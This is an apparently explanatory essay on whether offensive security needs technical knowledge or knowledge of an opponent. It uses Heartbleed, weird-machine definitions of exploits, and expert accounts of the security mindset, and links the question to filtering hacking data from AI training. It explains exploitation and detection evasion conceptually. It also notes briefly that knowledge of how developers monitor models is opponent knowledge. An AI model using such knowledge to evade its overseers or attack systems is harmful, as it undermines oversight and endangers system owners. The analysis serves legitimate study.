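# Is Hacking Technical Knowledge or Knowledge of an Opponent? Offensive Security and the Restriction of AI Models

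## Background: attacking software, and four things an attacker can know

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems, or of working out how somebody could. Criminals and intelligence services do it for their own ends, and companies pay people to attack their products so that they can repair the weak points first. The work has three parts, which usually come in this order. Vulnerability research is the search for a flaw that lets someone make a system break one of its own security rules, for instance the rule that one customer may not read another customer's messages. Exploit development turns the flaw into an input, or a series of inputs, that actually breaks the rule. In the worst cases the exploit lets the attacker run any program on the target, which is called arbitrary code execution. Intrusion planning concerns the whole operation against an organisation's computers,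 from choosing the target to reaching the goal, and exploits are only a part of it. (Flaw and exploit also have formal definitions, but the plain ones are enough to start with.)

It is not obvious what sort of knowledge this requires. A flaw in a program is a fact about a machine, but it is there because someone made a mistake, and the organisation under attack employs other people who may notice the attack and respond.

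### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw that became public on 7 April 2014, illustrates all three activities. It was in OpenSSL, a free library of cryptographic code that many web servers use for encrypted connections (those with "https" addresses). In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first, including at least 44 of the top 100.

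Transport Layer Security (TLS), an encryption protocol, has an optional feature called the heartbeat, which lets either end of a connection check that the other is still there. One side sends a short piece of data and a number giving its length, and the other side sends the same data back. OpenSSL copied that many bytes from its memory into the reply without checking the number against the amount of data that had arrived. If a sender supplied 5 bytes but gave the length as 500, the reply contained those 5 bytes and the next 495 in memory. The length field is two bytes long, so it can hold a number no larger than 65,535, which is the source of the "up to 64k of memory" in the advisory from OpenSSL (2014). The extra bytes could include passwords or session tokens, the codes a site uses to recognise a user who has already logged in.

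According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March while reviewing the source code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April with a fuzz tester, a tool that feeds a program many malformed inputs and monitors it for misbehaviour. The code had been public for two years by then. Wheeler attributes the delay partly to developers testing their programs mostly with correct input, which did not trigger this flaw. Tools that measure how much of a program the tests exercise did not help either, since they cannot detect a missing check.

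Knowing about the flaw did not settle what an attacker could do with it. The great prize was a server's private key, the secret number with which a site proves its identity. The internet company Cloudflare had early warning and spent much of twelve days trying to extract a key from its own software. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014) gives the reasoning: the server loaded its key at start-up, low in memory, later requests landed higher up, and the flaw only exposed what lay above the request. Theft of the key therefore seemed very hard and perhaps impossible. To test this the company put up a deliberately vulnerable server and invited the public to try. About nine hours later two people had the key, one of them after 2.5 million requests and the other after around 100,000. Cloudflare's engineers had the source code, the fix and a correct account of the bug, and they were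 still wrong about its consequences. (Heartbleed only leaks memory and does not itself give arbitrary code execution. Whatever control an attacker got came second-hand, through the stolen secrets.)

*Attackers Exploit the Heartbleed OpenSSL Vulnerability to Circumvent Multi-factor Authentication on VPNs* (Glyer and DiGiamo, 2014) describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant investigated. From 8 April, the day after Heartbleed was disclosed, an attacker used the flaw against a client's VPN appliance, the gateway through which staff connect from outside. The attacker collected session tokens from the appliance's memory and took over the sessions of employees who had already logged in, which bypassed the second authentication step. The attacker then tried to reach other machines and gain higher privileges. However, the client had installed a detection rule for Heartbleed traffic, and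 it raised more than 17,000 alerts. Some of this noise was unavoidable, because each request returns a random slice of memory and an attacker will probably need hundreds. Anyone who checked the VPN logs could also see single sessions switching between the employee's address and a distant one, often within a second or two.

### One flaw under three descriptions

The first way to describe Heartbleed is as a fact about the code. Durumeric and colleagues write that "the peer trusts the attacker-specified length of an attacker-controlled message". "Trusts" here means that the program copies as much data as the message specifies, without checking the amount. Someone could establish this by reading or running the program, without knowing who wrote it or what heartbeats are for.

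Heartbleed is also a departure from a specification. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for the feature, requires the receiver to silently discard any message whose stated payload length is too large, but OpenSSL answered such messages. Durumeric and colleagues used this departure to survey the internet for vulnerable servers without reading any private memory. They sent a harmless malformed request that the standard forbids a server to answer. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL replied with a little random padding, while corrected versions did not reply.

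Finally, there is the man who wrote the code, Robin Seggelmann, who had been working on OpenSSL as part of a research project at the University of Münster. He told Grubb, in *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*, that he had "missed validating a variable containing a length". A member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the change and missed it too. Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014) adds that although thousands of large companies relied on the software, nobody took the time to review the code after its release. Seggelmann almost certainly knew that lengths might be false, since he is the first-named author of the standard that contains the missing rule. So although the code behaves as if he assumed the stated length would be true, "assumed" may be too strong. In a statement that Deutsche Telekom's *Heartbleed developer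 talks about the error in OpenSSL programm* printed without his name, he calls the error a failure to check and "a simple mistake". It looks more like a lapse than a false belief, and a useful account of what designers get wrong has to include lapses.

All of these accounts are true of the same few lines of code, but they suggest different ways to look for the next flaw. An attacker can examine what the program does, compare that with what it should do, or ask what its author probably forgot.

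### Four kinds of knowledge

Each description corresponds to a kind of knowledge, and the Mandiant case adds one more. The division below is this reference's own working distinction.

| Kind | What it is knowledge of | In the case of Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|
| System knowledge | What a program or machine actually does | The copy runs past the end of the message into memory that may hold old passwords |
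| Specification knowledge | What the system ought to do, written down or implied | A message with too large a stated length should get no reply |
| Designer knowledge | What the people who built the system believed, overlooked or usually get wrong | Programmers forget to check lengths that come from outside |
| Opponent knowledge | How a defender will notice, interpret and respond to what the attacker does | Whether anyone watches heartbeat traffic, and what they do when an alert goes off |

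Exploit development depends heavily on knowledge of the system. In *Composition Patterns of Hacking*, Bratus, Bangert and colleagues find that its workflow is much like that of ordinary software engineering, except that software engineers program with an interface's specified behaviour and exploit engineers with what the running system actually contains. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* similarly describes hacking as ignoring a system's abstractions in favour of the parts underneath. Knowledge of people also matters. Bratus and colleagues note that when a programmer passes too little context from one component to another, the receiving code accepts more of its input unchecked, and that exploit developers explore this "gap in assumptions". The gap is a property of the system, but knowing how programmers think may be the quickest way to find one.

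Mehta's search was probably a case of this. ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files* reports that he went through the TLS code line by line, and that he looked there mainly because of a run of bugs in other encryption software earlier that year. Those bugs were evidence about how people write this kind of code, but they didn't show anything definite about OpenSSL. Codenomicon's fuzz tester found the same flaw twelve days later by sending malformed messages to the program, so designer knowledge can evidently direct a search without being necessary.

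Designer knowledge and opponent knowledge are easy to confuse because both are about people. The term "adversary modelling", meaning reasoning from a representation of another agent's beliefs, aims and likely responses, certainly covers opponent knowledge and, on a wide reading, designer knowledge too. An important difference is that a designer's assumption is fixed once the software ships. Seggelmann's code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and went out in a release the following March. For the next two years, nothing an attacker tried could change the omission in those copies, so an attacker could study it at leisure.

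Defenders responded at very different speeds. Durumeric and colleagues found that all but five of the 100 most popular sites had patched within 24 hours of disclosure, and every vulnerable site in the top 500 had patched within 48 hours. Others were much slower, and 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. When the researchers wrote to the operators of servers that remained vulnerable, patching rose by 47%. An attacker in late April could find out with one probe whether a given server still had the flaw, but not how long the operator would leave it there or whether the probe would prompt somebody to read the logs.

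The same people can play both parts. OpenSSL's developers acted as defenders when they released a corrected version on the day of the announcement. But the mistake stays in the copies already installed until someone replaces them.

### Technical or strategic?

Technical knowledge here means knowledge of how things work, and strategic knowledge means knowledge of how to get your way among agents who have their own aims. The contrast comes from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes it as the difference between acting on a passive world and acting on one that tries to anticipate you. Kicking a rock down a hill requires knowing about its mass and the slope, but kicking a person down the hill also requires hiding your intentions and thinking about what the person will do next. In the entry's longer example, a traveller must choose between three bridges: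 one safe, one exposed to falling rocks and one full of cobras. With enough observation, the traveller can estimate the probability of each danger and choose. This no longer works if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, because the pursuer can also work out any good reason for picking a particular bridge.

Most work on Heartbleed involved a target that did not react to the attacker. Cloudflare's test server did not move its key when people looked for it, and the two people who got the key needed persistence and an understanding of memory. The Mandiant intruder, by contrast, faced defenders who could cut off the session. These examples suggest a reasonable first approximation, in which vulnerability research and exploit development fall under technical knowledge and intrusion planning falls under strategic knowledge.

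Designer knowledge is harder to classify. It is knowledge of what people believe and forget, which sounds like psychology, but the situation is passive in the game theorist's sense because a programmer who wrote the code in 2011 is not reacting to the attacker. It counts as technical if the worry is about skill at outwitting people, but not if the worry is about knowledge of minds. Even system knowledge is used in a conflict, since a vulnerability exists only relative to a rule that somebody wants kept. For system knowledge, it seems right to reply that purpose does not change content, because a burglar's knowledge of locks is the same as a locksmith's. But that does not make the whole craft technical, because an attacker also needs to know what the defenders are doing, just as a burglar needs to know whether the owner is at home.

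### Why the label matters for AI

The question matters in practice because some developers try to make AI systems safer by keeping certain subjects out of what they learn. This is called domain restriction, and the most common method is data filtering, which removes documents or tasks on a chosen subject from the training material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a typical pipeline, in which hand-written rules and machine-learning classifiers identify documents related to biological threats and remove them before training. The aim is to produce a model that lacks this knowledge but is otherwise about as well informed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another method, which concentrates the unwanted knowledge in a few of the model's parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters before release and perhaps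 keep a complete version for trusted users. The alternative to domain restriction is to let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse or to "unlearn". *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) observes that further training can quickly undo unlearning, while filtering holds up better, although its own experiments used medical text, not hacking. Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied domain restriction to offensive security. It cut hacking data from its new model before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

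Developers can have different reasons for filtering training data, and the reason affects which documents they remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes filtering against dangerous capabilities from filtering against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Filtering against misalignment might remove texts about how developers test and monitor their models. These texts contain opponent knowledge, with the overseer in the place of the defender. Some researchers would go further and keep models of human beings out of certain systems. Someone worried about misalignment may well want an AI that is good at engineering and poor at manoeuvring around people, and therefore a rule that removes strategic subjects and keeps technical ones. Whoever writes that rule has to decide whether hacking counts as strategic or technical.

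The documents about Heartbleed show how awkward the sorting would be. The heartbeat standard is plainly technical, and a model that writes network software needs it, but it also contains the rule whose omission from the code caused the flaw. Cloudflare's article mostly explains how servers arrange their memory, and Cloudflare wrote it to find out whether a key could leak. Seggelmann's interview is about human error and would be little use to an attacker. Glyer and DiGiamo's report, which describes what gave the intruder away, comes closest to being strategic, but they wrote it to help other organisations check their own logs.

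## Vulnerability and exploit: whether the definitions refer to a designer's mind

There is a simple argument that all hacking is adversary modelling, including the parts that look purely technical:

1. A flaw is a mismatch between what a system does and what someone intended it to do.
2. To find or use the mismatch, an attacker has to represent the intention.
3. To represent an intention is to model a mind.

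If all three premises are true, an attacker who studies a program alone is still reasoning about whoever designed it. An AI model with no knowledge of people should then be unable to find flaws, and a domain restriction that removed strategic subjects from training would have to remove vulnerability research as well.

Premise 2 is about what attackers need in practice, so it depends on evidence about human experts and automated tools, which later sections cover. Premises 1 and 3 are about what a flaw is and what it takes to represent an intention, so they can be tested against precise definitions.

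### The machine the programmer wanted

The best-known definition rests on the idea that an attacker finds a second, unplanned computer inside the target and programs it. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, called this a "weird machine" in a 2009 talk. Dullien formally defined the idea in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. Dullien's 2016 talk on the same material, *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, lists the informal definitions then in circulation, including "I recognize an exploit when I see it" and "Magic".

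Dullien starts from the finite-state machine, which is a set of states plus a rule that gives the next state and the output for each state and input. Real computers have finite memory, so a large enough finite-state machine can describe any real program. Someone who commissions software wants one particular machine, the *intended finite-state machine*. That machine can't be bought, so the programmer writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer behave like it. Dullien therefore treats software as an emulator, possibly a faulty one.

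Dullien describes a program this way because, he argues, nobody can define a software "flaw" without considering what a bug-free version would have been. The intended machine is that version, and it is free of bugs by definition.

The next step compares the two machines. A state of the computer consists of the contents of its memory, the program, and the line that will run next. Dullien sorts these states into three groups:

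- A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine. Several sane states can represent the same intended state, for instance when the same records sit in memory in a different order.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, because the computer needs several instructions for what the intended machine does in one. It must lead to the intended next state whatever further input arrives, and it must do so before the computer outputs anything.
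- A *weird* state is any other state.

Heartbleed shows why the condition about output is needed. A server that has just copied somebody's password into a heartbeat reply returns to normal a moment later, whatever the attacker does. But it sends the reply first, so the state is weird and not transitory.

A program usually cannot detect that it has entered a weird state. It keeps running code that its author wrote for sane states, which typically turns one weird state into another. The next state depends on the input, so whoever supplies the input is in effect choosing instructions. The weird machine is the computing device that results when a program's ordinary operations act on weird states. Its instruction set is an unintended result of how someone wrote the program, and the attacker has to discover what each instruction does.

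Exploitation then has three parts. The attacker brings the system into a suitable sane state (setup), moves it from there into a weird state (instantiation), and sends inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property (programming). A security property is a statement about states, inputs and outputs that is true of the intended machine and that somebody has included in its specification. Many weird states never lead to such a violation, and these are ordinary bugs.

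### One flipped bit in two programs

Dullien's worked example is a small server that stores secrets. A user sends a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair. If it already has that password, it outputs the stored secret and deletes the pair. Otherwise it outputs 0.

The security property is that you must know or guess the password to get the secret. Dullien makes this exact with a game, borrowing the method from cryptography. The attacker first commits to a strategy, in the form of a probability distribution over finite-state machines that can talk to the server. The defender then draws a password and a secret at random. A machine drawn from the attacker's distribution interacts with the server for some number of steps, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker's machine interacts for some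 further steps. If *n* is the total number of the attacker's steps, the property is

P(the server outputs the defender's secret) ≤ *n* / 2³²

so the attacker does no better than one guess per step. Dullien then gives the attacker an extra power. Once, after the defender has stored the pair, the attacker may pause the program, flip a single bit anywhere in memory except in seven protected cells, and let the program continue.

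One version of the server keeps its pairs in a linked list. Each entry takes up three cells, for the password, the secret and a link, which is the number of the cell where the next entry starts. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs until two of the attacker's own entries (A and B below) sit directly in front of the defender's:

| Cell | Contents | How the server reads the cell after the flip |
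|---|---|---|
| 3 | Password A | Password |
| 4 | Secret A | Secret |
| 5 | Link to cell 6 | Link to cell 7 |
| 6 | Password B | (skipped) |
| 7 | Secret B | Password |
| 8 | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Link |
| 10 | Defender's secret | |

In binary, 6 is 110 and 7 is 111, so one flipped bit in cell 5 makes the link point one cell too far. The server now reads everything in the next entry one place off. When the attacker sends secret B as if it were a password, the server finds a match, outputs the contents of cell 8 and deletes the entry. As part of the deletion, it writes 12, the number of the next free cell, into the entry's link. But the server now uses cell 9 as the link, and cell 9 held the defender's password. This replaces the random password with 12, and the attacker then asks for the secret that belongs to password 12.

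The early storing and retrieving were the setup, the flip was the instantiation, and the last two inputs were the program. After the flip, the server ran only its normal code for searching and deleting.

The other version uses a flat array, which has no links to corrupt. Each pair takes up two cells, and the server searches from one end to the other. A flipped bit can alter a stored password or secret, turn one of them into zero, or give two entries the same password. Dullien shows that in each case an attacker without the flip could get the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra interactions. For example, to change one bit of a secret, the attacker can retrieve the pair and store the altered version. Getting it into the same slot may require filling up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and then removing them, which takes up to 9,998 interactions. If the attacker does not know the password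 in a slot, flipping one of its bits only replaces one unknown number with another.

Ten thousand extra guesses among 4.3 billion possible passwords are worth very little. (Dullien's stated conclusion is stronger, namely that the flip cannot even double the attacker's chances. As printed, the last step of the proof only works for attacks of at least 10,000 interactions. For shorter ones the argument still keeps the chance of success below one in 200,000, so not much hangs on this.)

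In this game, the attacker is a fixed set of powers and the defender is a random draw of two numbers, so neither player is a mind. The proof covers every strategy that the attacker's powers allow, clever or stupid.

The programmer wanted both servers to do the same thing. Someone who knew exactly what that was still could not tell which server a single flipped bit can break, because that depends on the choice of data structure.

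### How much of the designer is in the definition

Dullien uses the programmer's intention only to pick out a machine for comparison. This intended machine is the one "the programmer intends to have", and without it there are no weird states, so Dullien appears at first to support premise 1. But the rest is a relation between two machines, which anyone who has both descriptions can work out.

It is also doubtful that anybody ever had the intended machine in mind. The toy server needs a separate state for every possible set of up to 5,000 pairs, which is far more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A programmer thinks of a short rule, and the machine is whatever follows from it. Real software may not even have a complete rule, since Dullien notes that programmers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist.

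Working definitions in the security industry refer to the designer even less. The CVE Program catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to do harm, or a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". If a product's supplier decides that the product has a vulnerability, the other organisations that assign numbers should agree. But if the supplier denies that a publicly disclosed problem is a vulnerability, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme decides.

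Dennett (1990) takes a similar position on artefacts in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, arguing that an inventor "is not the final arbiter of what an artifact is" and that users decide what it is for. He treats the inventor as one more user, who usually but not always knows the device better than the rest. One of his examples is a bottle with a faded label that reads either "for feeling faint" or "for peeling paint". Anyone about to drink from it needs to know what the liquid does, whatever its maker had in mind. The maker's intention is often the simplest guide to what a thing is for, but that makes it evidence about the artefact, not part of the definition.

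So premise 1 needs an amendment. A flaw is a mismatch between what a system does and some standard for what it should do. The designer's intention is one possible standard, and the next question is what happens if you replace it with another.

### Source code in place of the programmer's head

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, replace the model in the programmer's head with the meaning of the source code. They object that the mental model is underspecified and that programmers rarely think in state machines. Programmers write in a high-level language, whose semantics (the rules for what each construct does) determine how a program can behave. A compiler translates the program into a lower-level language, where it may be able to do more. An exploit is an attack that gets the compiled program to do something the source program could never do,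 whatever its surroundings.

Let V be a piece of source code and V↓ its compiled form. Write C[V] for V running in surroundings C, such as the other code and the inputs V interacts with. An attack A on the compiled form is an exploit if there is no C in the source language for which C[V] behaves like A[V↓]. The weird machine of V is the set of behaviours that exploits can produce.

In their simplest example, a program prints a number x, and its source language has no negative numbers. The compiler translates the program into a language that does have them. An attacker who can set x in the compiled version can make it print −1, which the source program could never do, so this is an exploit. The weird machine is the set of all negative numbers. Suppose the programmer adds a check that prints x if x is at least zero and otherwise does nothing. One exploit remains, because the source program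 always prints something and the compiled version can print nothing. If the check prints 0 instead of doing nothing, no exploits are left.

None of this requires asking what the programmer was thinking. A defender of premise 3 might reply that the semantics of a programming language record its designers' intentions, and that programmers adopt those intentions when they use it. That is a fair account of where the standard comes from, but representing a standard is different from representing the people who hold it. A spelling checker, for example, compares words with a list that lexicographers compiled, but it contains no model of a lexicographer.

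Premise 3 is plausible mainly because "intention" can mean two things. It can mean what the designer intended, for example that the server should discard a message with a false length. It can also mean the designer's state of mind, including what they believed and what they overlooked. An attacker can know the intended rule, which is specification knowledge, without knowing the designer's state of mind, which is designer knowledge.

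Using source code as the standard produces some odd results, which Paykin and colleagues acknowledge. A program that stores its users' passwords unencrypted is not exploitable under their definition, since the source code permits that. A program that runs out of memory is exploitable if the source language assumes unlimited memory. An attack that prints a password written into the program itself doesn't count as an exploit, because other source code could have printed the same word, but the same attack does count if the program loads the password from a protected file. (By this reasoning Heartbleed should count too, as it reveals data that the surrounding code had no legitimate way to access.) In the borderline case of a program that breaks the rules of its language harmlessly, they chose their definition "after some debate" because it fitted their informal idea of an exploit, and they accept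 that some readers will disagree. Choosing a good formal standard therefore still requires human judgement, though applying it does not.

They also find a gap in Dullien's definition. A program can move between two sane states by a transition that the intended machine lacks. For example, locked and unlocked are both sane states for a door, but it should not go from locked to unlocked without a key. Such a transition involves no weird state, so it is not exploitation in Dullien's sense, although the program plainly misbehaves.

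### Four hard cases

The standards give different results in unusual cases. The table compares three standards: what the programmer intended, what the source language allows, and what security rule the system's owners or users want kept.

| Case | Against the programmer's intention? | Against the source language? | Against the owners' or users' rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault changes memory | Yes | Yes, if the result is impossible in the source language | Yes, if it gives an attacker access |
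| Nobody wrote a specification | Depends on what the programmer had in mind | Still has an answer | Depends on what people can reasonably expect |
| An attacker uses features exactly as built | Often no, for each part separately | Often no | Yes |
| The programmer put in a backdoor | No | No, if it is in the source code | Yes |

**Hardware faults.** In some memory chips, repeated access to one group of cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, an effect known as Rowhammer. Attackers have used it to gain control of computers. The programmer need not have made any mistake, and Dullien points out in his talk that even a provably correct program can be exploitable. A proof of correctness shows that software alone cannot lead to a weird state, which does not help when a hardware fault changes a bit. Practically every programmer assumes that memory keeps its contents, which could be called a wrong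 assumption, but knowing about it does not help an attacker work out which bit to flip.

Premise 3 is most convincing when there is no written specification. A hospital's code doesn't settle whether a receptionist should be able to open a patient's file, so if nobody has written the rule down, an attacker or auditor has to work out what people would expect. The CVE rules require this kind of judgement when they treat default settings with "surprising, or unexpected security behavior" as vulnerabilities. However, the expectations that matter are mostly those of users and the public, not the designer. The rules even allow for new vulnerabilities that arise because attitudes change, with unencrypted network protocols as an example. The designer of such a protocol may have meant it to be unencrypted, and its code may not have changed in twenty years.

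**Features used as built.** Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective*, an introduction to research on weird machines in processors, observes that advanced exploits mostly reuse the target's mechanisms "as designed". A programmer's error is only one of many ways in. Spectre and Meltdown, which attack the methods processors use to save time, at first seemed peculiar to one type of chip, but researchers have since found more than 50 families of such behaviour across all modern high-performance processors. Bratus and Shubina say in *Overlooked Foundations* that features can be even more useful to an attacker than bugs.

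Sometimes a system is exploitable even though no component is faulty. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes platforms that pass data through a chain of processing stages. Two correct stages can together form a weird machine, because the later stage trusts whatever the earlier one produces, including text that came from an outsider. Both stages work as their designers intended. Whoever joined them presumably didn't want outsiders to run commands on the platform, so the result does conflict with someone's wishes. But nearly every computer owner has that wish, so an attacker can assume it without studying anyone in particular.

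**Deliberate backdoors.** A deliberate backdoor is a flaw for the customer whose data it exposes, but premise 1 does not count it as one if "someone" means the programmer, because it does what the programmer intended. The source-code standard does not count it as a flaw either, unless it was added during compilation. Under the CVE rules, a product that someone has altered to make it malicious may count as a vulnerability, but general-purpose malicious software never does, presumably because it has no legitimate users whose rules it could break.

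Heartbleed is a useful test because Seggelmann had to deny publicly that he put the flaw in on purpose. If he had been lying, the code, the leaked memory and the requests that leaked it would all have been the same. His intent matters a great deal for judging him, but an attacker could exploit the flaw without knowing what he intended.

### Exploit writing as a kind of programming

If exploits are programs for weird machines, writing one should resemble ordinary programming. In their paper on composition patterns, Bratus and colleagues compare the two jobs, listing six steps for each. The software engineer designs data types, decides how data will flow between components, and writes the code. A compiler then translates the code, the operating system loads it, and it runs. The exploit engineer first finds where the system accepts input, then works out which components trust which, traces how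 data changes as it passes through them, and collects small effects that inputs can reliably cause. The last two steps are arranging the target's memory and delivering the finished input.

The main difference between software engineers and exploit engineers is that exploit engineers have to discover the programming language they use. They also treat each side effect, which software engineers try to hide, as a possible instruction. Handbooks are of limited use because they describe systems at a high level, and the exploit engineer needs to know what happens to individual bits. Some functions, such as a language module that nobody switches on, may go unused for years, so watching the system in normal use will not reveal them.

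None of the six steps is about a person. The "trust" in the second step is a relation between components, as it was with Heartbleed. People come in when the paper explains why there is so much to find, which is that programmers work with abstractions and mostly forget what lies underneath. (How far attackers rely on knowing this belongs to premise 2.)

Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) do refer to a mind in *Exploit Programming*, where they write that a working exploit always reveals "someone's incorrect assumptions" about what the system can compute. They regard an exploit as a constructive proof that a system can perform a computation, because the exploit makes the system perform it. This refutes anyone who believed the computation was impossible, including people the exploit's writer has never heard of. The paper's example involves e-mail users. When e-mail was plain text, experts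 laughed at a hoax which warned that merely reading a certain message would harm your computer. They were right until e-mail programs began to accept messages containing executable code. The assumption became false because the software changed, and one could establish that by examining the software.

Bratus and Shubina make a similar remark in *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, an essay against regulating exploits. They hold that exploit programming differs technically from normal programming only in creating computation that the target's engineers did not anticipate. This refers to the engineers' minds, but it requires only that they failed to expect something, so an attacker does not need to represent any expectation of theirs.

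The hard part seems to be understanding the machine itself. Dullien lists memory errors that much of the security community was wrongly convinced nobody could exploit, including bugs in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server. Cloudflare made the same kind of mistake about the Heartbleed keys. Calling a flaw harmless means claiming that no harmful program exists for a computer that nobody designed and nobody has programmed before. Those experts could have known the designers' intentions perfectly and still been wrong.

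### Mitigations: a defender's reasoning in fixed form

Mitigations look like a better case for adversary modelling, because developers build them with attackers in mind. A mitigation is a protection that makes flaws of any kind harder to exploit. Dullien discusses three common ones. A stack cookie is a value that the program places next to sensitive data and checks later, so that it can stop if something has overwritten the value. Address space layout randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Control-flow integrity lets the program jump between instructions only in ways that its author planned.

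An attacker who gets past a mitigation may not have to reason about its author. In Dullien's framework a mitigation is one more part of the system. It changes which weird states an attacker can reach and what the inputs do there, which leaves the attacker with a slightly different weird machine to program. Control flow in the linked-list server stayed intact throughout the attack, so perfect control-flow integrity would not have protected the secret. You can see this from what the mitigation checks, without knowing why somebody chose to check it.

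Attack and defence even share techniques. *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering Textbooks* points out that an exploit and a defensive module that inserts itself into a program are both likely to depend on reliably joining their code to the target's.

Still, a mitigation reflects its designer's beliefs about attackers, which can be too narrow. Dullien complains that defenders get promoted for countermeasures against one technique, which attackers then bypass. He compares this to banning a single idiom in a programming language, because the attacker finds another way to say the same thing and can reuse it against the same target. He prefers mitigations that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, however the attacker got there. An attacker could save time by asking which technique the designer was worried about. That would be designer knowledge, but whether the bypass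 works depends on the mechanism.

The CVE rules make an exception for mitigations that are "inherently imperfect". An attacker who bypasses one has defeated its author's intention, but the bypass does not normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or this particular implementation has a flaw. Defeating a designer's purpose therefore isn't enough to make something a flaw, which is another reason to amend premise 1.

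Randomisation gives the attacker less reason to think about the defender's mind, although the defender's deliberate unpredictability might make it seem more like a contest. Unlike the fugitive's choice of bridge, a memory layout from a random number generator has no reasons behind it to reconstruct. The attacker can estimate probabilities or look for a way to read the layout out of memory, and Dullien doubts that further randomisation adds much if the attacker can read the layout.

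This changes when we consider several years instead of a single release. Dullien describes the field's history as a sequence of mitigations and bypasses. Bratus and Shubina describe a similar cycle for features that began outside security, such as power management, in which attackers show what a feature can really do and defenders then redesign it. A release doesn't change once it ships, but an attacker who wants an exploit to work next year as well has to guess what the vendor will change. A vendor that has seen the exploit has good reason to change whatever it relied on.

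## Thinking like an attacker: what human experts draw on

The second premise of that argument, that an attacker has to represent what somebody intended, can be compared with how people find flaws in practice. Votipka (2020) wrote in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* that this work still generally required human intelligence. Security people often describe their skill as thinking like somebody else, and call it the "security mindset" or "adversarial thinking". Each of these names covers several abilities, only some of which involve another person's mind, so the names support the premise less than they appear to.

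### The ant farm

In *The Security Mindset*, the best-known account of the subject, Schneier (2008) recalls opening an ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with your address so that the company could mail you some. The friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone you named. Good security professionals, he writes, see everything this way, and can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift.

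Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* quotes the central passage of his essay. Engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset involves thinking like an attacker or a criminal about how things "can be made to fail".

Noticing a flaw is different from thinking like a criminal. Schneier noticed that a mail-order process accepts any address without checking that it belongs to the buyer. He didn't need to know what anyone at the company believed. Heartbleed was a similar flaw, in which software accepted a length without checking it. You only need to think about the criminal when you ask why anybody would want to send ants to a stranger, and as Princeton CITP remarks, your first reaction to the story may well be "So what?"

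"Think like an attacker" is mostly advice for defenders, who have to imagine aims they don't share. Real attackers already know their own aims. So part of the adversary modelling that such phrases seem to describe is the defender's job, and we can learn little from it about what attackers need to know.

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the skill as even less psychological. Its examples include a burglar who cuts through a hotel wall because the door is too well guarded, and the physicist Richard Feynman, who got classified papers at Los Alamos by reaching in underneath the locked drawers. The essay similarly reduces a security guard to a rule, "if laminated plastic, allow in", which an intruder can satisfy with a badge-shaped piece of plastic. The intruder knows something about people, but only which input produces which output, and that knowledge stops working once the guard starts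 to wonder what the visitor wants. Stage magic fits this description less well. According to the essay, tricks work because the audience believes nobody would go to so much trouble, so the magician needs some idea of what an audience thinks is reasonable.

The essay also has an argument against the premise. Someone who knows how a system is supposed to work has more to "unsee", just as writers miss typos in their own text because they know what it ought to say. If this is right, keeping the designer's intention in mind can sometimes make flaws harder to find. An attacker would still need some rule to recognise a flaw as a flaw. The essay also relies on analogy, so it only suggests how experts might think.

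### Strategic reasoning as one part of three

"Think like a hacker" is hard to turn into a syllabus, so security teachers have a practical reason to define it more precisely. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) found two earlier attempts at a definition. Melissa Dark, an editor at a security magazine, described the ability to look at a system's rules and think about how to subvert them, which a person can do alone with a puzzle. The computer scientist Fred Schneider called adversarial thinking "the very essence of game theory", which requires another player.

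Hamman and Hopkinson include both by using the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory of intelligence, which divides the intellect into analytical, creative and practical abilities. The last column below, which is not in their paper, relates these three abilities to the four kinds of knowledge.

| Part | What it means in hacking | Their example | Knowledge it mostly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Understanding protocols, programming languages and operating systems in depth | Overflowing an area of memory | System |
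| Creative | Using technology in unexpected ways that expose unsafe assumptions | Splitting network packets in ways nobody planned for | System and specification, perhaps designer |
| Practical | Planning an attack, evading detection, getting round obstacles | Social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access | Opponent |

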